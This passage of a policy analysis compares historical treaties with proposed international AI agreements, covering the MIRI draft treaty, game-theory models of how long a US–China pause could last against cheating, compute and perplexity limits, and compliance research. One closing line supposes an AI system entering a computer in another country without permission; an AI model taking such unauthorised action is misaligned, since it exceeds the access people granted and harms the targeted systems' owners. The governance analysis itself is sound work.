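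The MIRI draft protects secrets less well. Developers of medium-sized models would have to report all their training code and data. Inspectors could not carry the data out of the building, but the technical body would pass everything it learned to the US and Chinese governments. The rival government would learn little about the latest techniques, since these developers could use only methods on the approved list, but it could still learn a good deal about a company's data.

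### Why a leader might join

A state that expects to win the AI race has the least reason to stop it. Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of its choice. They set the value of an agreement at 1, and the value of both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Write U for the value of winning, p for the risk that a race ends in catastrophe, and w for the state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. The state prefers the agreement when

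U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, so a state should cooperate if its chance of winning is below 74 percent. They add that even a leader with an 80 percent chance might join, given plausible values. It would not join with the values in their example, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the value of 1 for cooperating. The leader would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 percent, or if its rival offered concessions worth more than 0.08.

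The result depends heavily on how much a government values winning. If winning is worth 2, the leader should race whenever its chance of winning is above 56 percent. In the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than the formula suggests.

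### How long a pause could last

Even if both states joined, their reasons to comply could weaken over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader and a follower six months behind that both stop developing AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waited a year, it would need only 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7. The gap between their AI systems stays the same during the pause, but the follower gains more chips to close it, so the leader has less time to notice and respond.

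In Gan's example, each state gets a payoff of 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not find out in time. If the rival does find out in time, it resumes development and the race restarts. A state therefore gains 0.7 by cheating undetected and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. As the time the follower needs to catch up shrinks, keeping the chance of detection that high takes more intensive inspections. A state won't accept monitoring that costs it more than 1.5, because it would then be better off in a race. In this example, monitoring reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower can catch up in 6.9 months.

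| Assumption changed | How long cooperation lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both states do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |
| The leader needs two months to resume development | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
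| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It fails from the start |

The pause in this example is due to end after 36 months. At 31.8 months, a cheating follower no longer has time to catch up before the restart, so the model stops applying, but cooperation does not break down at that point.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Some real conditions look less favourable to cooperation than the example. China has about a fifth as much AI supercomputing power as the United States, according to the United Nations panel. If a follower of that size were six months behind and learned nothing from the leader, cooperation would last about five months under Gan's formulas. Any learning from the leader would shorten that period.

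A 32 percent chance of detection is also uncomfortably low. It is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Leaders who feared extinction would surely want better protection, and would have to pay for more monitoring.

A very dangerous race can make an agreement harder to keep. Gan also considers a case in which racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. At first, the leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than restart such a race, so its threat to resume racing is not credible. After six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible. Cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

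Negotiators could make a longer pause possible by limiting the growth of computing power. The MIRI draft would allow the council to cap the number of AI chips produced each year. If computing power stopped growing altogether, the follower in Gan's model would need as long to catch up late in the pause as at the start, so the pause could last much longer. Plan A's five-year pause would probably need a cap of this kind. Restrictions on research would also help, because a secret improvement in training methods would speed up a cheater as extra chips do.

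### When the limits should end

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. A state could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. A small country might do that under pressure, but if the United States or China were leaving to build superintelligence, it would be giving up the chips it needed. Scher and colleagues mention, as one remedy, that each power could install a switch to permanently disable the other's chips, but they leave this out of the draft.

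Finke proposes a five-year treaty that would impose limits first and leave the decision about when to relax them for later. During the five years, a new organisation would work out what developers and governments had to achieve before the limits could be raised. The members would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

It is hard to write conditions that nobody can exploit. If the limits were due to rise after a long period without AI incidents, a state that wanted to keep them could stage an incident. A fixed end date gives companies a reason to prepare for a burst of development on that date. A panel of experts could judge the evidence more flexibly, but governments might disagree with the panel about how to weigh risks such as unemployment and loss of control against each other. Finke would give members the final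 decision partly for this reason.

Finke also recommends letting a member withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice when building began could resume development before the outsider overtook it. Four months is fairly short for an international agreement. In a sample of 86, about a quarter had notice periods of four months or less.

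Even with a short notice period, a state that announces its departure gives its rival time to prepare, which makes it less dangerous than the secret cheater in Gan's model. A 12-month notice period would mostly constrain honest governments, and some might refuse to join if they thought it would leave them unable to respond to a state outside the treaty.

### What the limits should measure

Compute is convenient to limit because developers and inspectors can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do until it exists. But compute is a good guide to danger only while the relationship between compute and capability remains stable.

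The link between training compute and capability is changing quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. An outside paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate continued for three years, a model trained at a fixed compute limit would be as capable as one that had originally needed more than 200 times as much compute.

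Kaplan's figures weaken the case for a treaty that limits only compute and strengthen the case for restricting research, which is the most intrusive part of the MIRI draft and the hardest to verify. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot rely on such estimates, and inspectors would need access to company records or to the chips. Counting chips would still be worthwhile, since Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

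On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Unlike a compute limit, a perplexity limit would apply to a model that improved through better methods.

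Kaplan objected four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

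Perplexity would also be difficult to use in a treaty between the United States and China. A model's score depends on the text it has to predict, and scores on English and Chinese texts are not directly comparable. The two governments would have to choose the texts together and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train on them. They would also learn a model's score only once training was under way. Perplexity might work better as an extra warning sign that prompts closer testing of a model whose compute is within the limit.

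### Objections, replies and public opinion

The most obvious drawback of a treaty is lost benefits. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use and allows exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, but it would stop progress in general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and financial markets, because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks the risk is about that large and that a pause would reduce it. A less certain government might prefer the conditional treaty, which would let development continue if the audits went well.

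A second worry is that the treaty would give states too much power, because they would track chips, approve training runs and monitor where AI researchers worked. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, perhaps fewer than ten people. They may be right if superintelligence is near and anyone can control it. But researchers would immediately lose the freedom to publish, whatever happened later. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspections to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any use of a device that can disable chips.

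American law might not allow the research restrictions. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such bans violate free speech. The Chinese government could impose the same restrictions without worrying that its courts would block them, so the treaty might take effect in China while American judges were still considering it.

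China has enforcement problems of its own. Its regulators are not independent of the Communist Party, and local officials win promotion by delivering economic growth, which gives those officials reason to protect a successful AI company in their region. During a 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong, the source of much of the illegal CFC-11, under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams.

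Central inspectors did get results once Beijing wanted them to, which partly answers this objection. China also accepts international inspections at civil nuclear sites, although its nuclear regulator is no more independent than its other regulators. A treaty could therefore call for competent regulators and outside inspections without requiring regulatory independence, which the Chinese system will not provide.

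Giving Beijing a lasting reason to comply would be harder. The MIRI draft bans research on better chips and requires the council's consent for any transfer of chipmaking equipment. Washington could therefore keep China's chip industry behind Taiwan's for as long as the treaty lasted, which Beijing already suspects it wants to do. If China caught up in chipmaking before a treaty took effect, it would have less reason to object to these rules, but it would also be less afraid of losing access to foreign chips if it left.

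Limits on AI have some public support, at least in the English-speaking countries where pollsters have asked. In a 2023 American survey by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, about half of respondents supported a pause on AI research and a quarter opposed it. In a British poll that *Time* reported in 2025, 60 percent favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. Finke notes that data from most other countries are sparse, and there seems to be no comparable poll from China, whose consent matters most besides America's. The surveys also asked about limits in general, and did not ask Americans whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

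## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The nine cases differ in what governments stood to gain and how much they had to give in return. The first five cases in the table are older agreements, and the last four are efforts on AI.

| Case | Incentive | How others could check | Bridge across language or law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline and accident agreements | Avoiding an accidental war | Hourly line tests, radar, both navies present at incidents | Each side writes its own language; fixed formats and codes | Long-lived; Russia kept sending launch notices after 2023 |
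| Civil aviation | Access to foreign markets | Published audits of regulators | Standard phrases and English tests | Nearly every state belongs; weak language tests |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Civil technology, allies' protection, fewer nuclear rivals | Inspections and intelligence | Five equally valid texts | 191 states joined; nine now have the bomb |
| Montreal Protocol | Trade ban and payments | Reported data and air samples | Chemical formulas; each state picks its own method | Every state joined; the ozone layer is recovering |
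| Cyber agreements | Threat of sanctions; help with evidence | Victims, intelligence agencies, unanswered requests | Neutral definition of a computer system | Hacking fell, but later charges allege more theft; UN convention not in force |
| US–China AI dialogue | Fewer false alarms; steadier relations | No published procedure | None yet; "incident" has no definition | Channel announced, no published rules |
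| Joint testing by AI institutes | Shared work and influence over methods | Members can repeat the tests | Translated prompts and native speakers | Three exercises, none with China |
| AI conventions and coalitions | A voice, chips, models or training | Mostly nothing | Broad wording; each state picks its own method | Many signatures, few duties |
| Draft treaties on frontier AI | Avoiding catastrophe; access to chips | Inspectors, chip counts, intelligence | Limits expressed as numbers | No government has taken up the most detailed draft |

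### When joining pays

The United States expected its controls on CFCs to repay their cost many times over even if no other country followed. None of the other cases offered so much to a state that acted alone. A hotline needs just one other party, and standard phrases for pilots become more useful with each country that adopts them. A state that limited frontier AI alone would fall behind and still face the danger from everyone else's systems. The United States and China would therefore have to accept a limit at the same time.

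A state that benefits from risk may not want even an agreement that requires little of it. Beijing has resisted extending crisis procedures to the Chinese and American coast guards, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and has avoided similar agreements with nearly all its neighbours, particularly the weaker ones with claims in the South China Sea. A stronger state can lose leverage when encounters become safer. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agreements to announce missile launches. It finds that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems have often failed because the parties lacked shared security interests.

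### Seeing a breach in time

The faster a state can gain from cheating, the faster others must notice it. Scientists took six years to announce the rise in CFC-11, yet the ozone layer is still expected to recover. In Gan's example of an AI pause, a follower that cheats catches up with the leader in a year or less. Of the older agreements, only those on incidents at sea and missile launches let states reliably detect breaches that fast, because the other side was watching when the breaches happened.

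Negotiators can sometimes make breaches easier to see by changing what the rule covers. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes how governments did this for oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978 the rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone was watching, and discharges ran from three to thirty times the legal limit. A 1978 convention required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and inspectors could check for these tanks in port. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo.

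An AI agreement could similarly regulate equipment, for example by requiring the slow cables between chips that the MIRI draft suggests. Inspectors can see a cable more easily than they can tell what a chip is computing. But an engineer could replace a cable after the inspectors left, whereas a shipowner cannot easily rebuild a tanker at sea.

### Shutting outsiders out

Aviation regulators, nuclear suppliers and members of the Montreal Protocol could all withhold something valuable from outsiders. Suppliers of advanced AI chips could do the same, but nobody can withhold a model from a country that has already downloaded it.

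The broadest evidence on whether such penalties matter is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier says that only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine their results, and that the team analysed 53 treaties.

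*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a review by Poirier and Hoffman, found that treaties on trade and finance generally made measurable progress towards their aims. It found no such effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. In these five fields, the only design choice associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement clauses.

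*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* suggests that trade is different because members of a trade agreement exchange concessions, so each has a direct interest in whether the others comply. A government gains no comparable benefit when another country treats its own citizens better.

The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty with a trade penalty, fits these findings. But the review covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it leaves out the Moscow–Washington hotline and the 2015 hacking accord, and it offers little evidence about a channel between Washington and Beijing. A treaty may also appear to have no effect because nobody has studied it well. And governments may accept enforcement clauses mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case the clauses would not have caused the results attributed to them.

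The finding on transparency probably means that inspections change little unless governments can respond effectively to what inspectors find, which they could not do in North Korea's case. It does not necessarily undermine proposals that rely on inspecting data centres.

Poirier adds that treaties negotiated by fewer than about five countries seem to do better, perhaps because the countries are already like-minded. The United States and China would be a small group but not a like-minded one. Treaties also seem to have their effects early. Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* reports much smaller effects from ratification than from signing, and none from entry into force. If AI treaties follow the same pattern, the Council of Europe's convention may already have had most of its effect, if any.

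### Did states promise only what they would have done anyway?

International lawyers often say that states keep nearly all their promises. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, point out that nobody has shown this statistically and that doing so would be hard. They ask, for example, how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They still think it more useful to assume that states generally try to comply.

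On their account, most breaches happen because the treaty is unclear, the government is unable to do what it promised, or the necessary changes take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without help. This "managerial" view favours clearer rules, technical assistance and discussion over punishment.

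Downs and colleagues objected that good compliance may show only that states avoid difficult promises. They compared treaties to a school orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals. The orchestra may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music, so it would be wrong to conclude from the mistakes alone that rehearsals were useless. Similarly, compliance with treaties that required little change doesn't show that enforcement is useless.

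A treaty's "depth" is how much it requires states to change from what they would have done without it. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, was shallow by this measure because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent.

A model of two countries that cut tariffs shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Each country is tempted to raise its tariff while the other keeps its low, and as the cuts get larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

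They also considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, because most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before it was ratified. That argument is persuasive for the United States, which had good reason to act anyway, but less so for China and India, whose CFC use was growing and which joined only once the trade ban and the payments were in place.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a more troubling case for AI, since Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent. Downs and colleagues call it one of the most ambitious arms agreements ever, and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent heavier than announced. Unclear wording cannot explain these discrepancies, although the treaty did leave "naval base" and "fortification" undefined. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding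 effectively to those it knew about.

The nine cases include both kinds of breach. Many countries missed the deadline for aviation English because they were not ready, so more time and training were sensible remedies. Iraq hid a weapons programme, and training would not have helped. When Russia was late in ending CFC production, it faced export restrictions but also received help, so both schools could cite the result as support.

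Breaches of an AI incident channel would probably look more like the aviation cases. A government might fail to report a break-in because its own company had not told it. A limit on frontier AI would be a deep agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense, and would give states strong reasons to cheat. It would also be hard to tell cheating from an unintended breach, because a government whose leading developer exceeded the limit could say, truthfully or not, that it had not known.

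Chayes and Chayes argue that agreements can survive some violations, just as police tolerate drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. They add that tolerance should depend on what is at stake. Under an AI agreement, a late incident report would rarely be disastrous, but one secret training run might be.

### Games about a shared catastrophe

States might keep an agreement out of fear of catastrophe alone if they all knew that going too far would ruin them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played a game for real money in groups of ten.

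Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip earned €0.05 for each member of the group, including the buyer. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each had a separate €20 to cover this loss and was not allowed to spend it on chips. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and said how many chips they would buy themselves, but neither was binding.

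Twenty groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, and 18 of them avoided the catastrophe. The other 20 knew only that a computerised spinning wheel would later pick a threshold between 100 and 200, and none of them avoided it. These groups proposed higher targets, averaging about 167 chips, but bought only about 79, and most students bought fewer chips than they had promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made no significant difference.

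Uncertainty about the threshold caused the collapse by turning a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who also buys 15 pays €6 and avoids a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also earns the buyer €0.05, so the student gets €0.20 from a chip that costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group.

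Cooperation can survive if the uncertainty is small enough. In this game, the range of possible thresholds can be no wider than

loss ÷ (price of an expensive chip − buyer's own return) = 15 ÷ (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction in five settings, with ten groups in each. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, so the new evidence is in the middle three.

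| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | They missed the threshold |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | They had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it |
| 140–160 | None | Catastrophe every time |
| 135–165 | None | Catastrophe every time |
| 100–200 | None | One group had a 7 percent chance of avoiding it |

Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a ten-round game in groups of five. Uncertainty about the threshold significantly reduced contributions when the average threshold required three-quarters of the players' money, but not when it required half. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a warning halfway through the game had no effect when it narrowed the range of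 possible thresholds by 70 percent, but sharply increased contributions when it narrowed the range by 90 percent.

Nobody knows at what point AI development would become catastrophic, or whether there is a single such point, and proposed compute limits vary widely. Unlike the students, governments also cannot agree on how likely each possible threshold is. This probably makes cooperation harder, since *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that cooperation suffered most when players did not know the probabilities either. These results suggest that slightly better evidence about AI risk may not change what governments do.

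By the same formula, if the loss were ten times as large, cooperation could survive a range about 158 chips wide, which is wider than the 100–200 range in which every group failed. Governments that took extinction seriously might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. Negotiators could also set their own threshold, as the MIRI draft does with 10²⁴ operations. Everyone would then know where the limit was, even if nobody knew where the danger began. But crossing it would not automatically hurt anyone, so governments would have to punish violations themselves. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend trade restrictions for this purpose.

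Students playing for a few euros cannot show how states would behave in an AI race. A student who held back chips saved a little money, whereas a state that broke an AI agreement might gain lasting power over its rival. The students were equals with no history of conflict, and after each game they learned what everyone had contributed. States can hide what they do, but they can also reward and punish each other for decades. The games are better evidence about the danger that governments will announce ambitious goals for avoiding a catastrophe and then do much less.

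### What language, law and political systems did

Most of the older agreements required governments to follow the same procedure but not to share the same values. American and Soviet sailors could use the same signal codes even though their governments disagreed about most other things. Shared values mattered more for the Council of Europe's conventions on AI and cybercrime, neither of which China has joined.

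Language was a real obstacle when people wanted to understand each other but could not do so in time, as with Khrushchev's letter during the Cuban missile crisis and the collision near Delhi. The AI institutes had a similar problem when automated judges misread answers in Telugu and Japanese. Practical remedies helped in these cases because nobody benefited from the misunderstanding.

Perfect translation would not have ended other disputes. Russia and China understand what Western governments mean by "cybersecurity", but want a treaty that also covers information they consider harmful. American and Chinese experts found it easier to agree on "detonator" than on "threat". The difference between "acknowledge" and "recognise" in the 1978 communiqué on Taiwan mattered because the two governments disagreed about the island's status.

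People who share a language can have the same kind of dispute. Chayes and Chayes recount an American argument over the English text of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. The Reagan administration wanted to develop such a defence in space and favoured a "broad" reading that would have allowed full testing, while Congress insisted on the traditional, stricter reading.

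The Soviet Union violated the same treaty even where its wording was clear. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand near a country's borders and face outwards, but Moscow built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and pointed it across Siberia. For years Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, before admitting the breach and agreeing to remove it.

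Chayes and Chayes note that negotiators who cannot settle a dispute sometimes deliberately choose a vague phrase that each side can read in its own way. A better translation would then reopen the dispute. Trump's "minimum guardrails" for AI may be such a phrase, if Xi agreed to it at all.

Differences in law were usually manageable when a treaty set a goal and let each government decide how to reach it, as the Montreal Protocol did. Law is a harder obstacle when a treaty requires something that a country's courts might strike down, such as an American ban on publishing AI research.

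Washington and Moscow agreed on hotlines and on limiting nuclear proliferation despite their different political systems. Those differences mattered more when one government had to trust how another would use its powers, as in the UN cybercrime convention. They can also make verification uneven. An American company's breach of an agreement might come out through a lawsuit or a newspaper, while Beijing might be able to hide a Chinese company's breach.

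The missing definition of an AI "incident" could reflect a problem of language, a conflict of interests or both. Negotiators could find out by proposing a narrow definition in both languages, such as an AI system entering a computer in the other country without permission. If both governments accepted it, better drafting would have solved much of the problem. If one refused despite understanding it, negotiators would need to ask what that government stood to lose by reporting such events.
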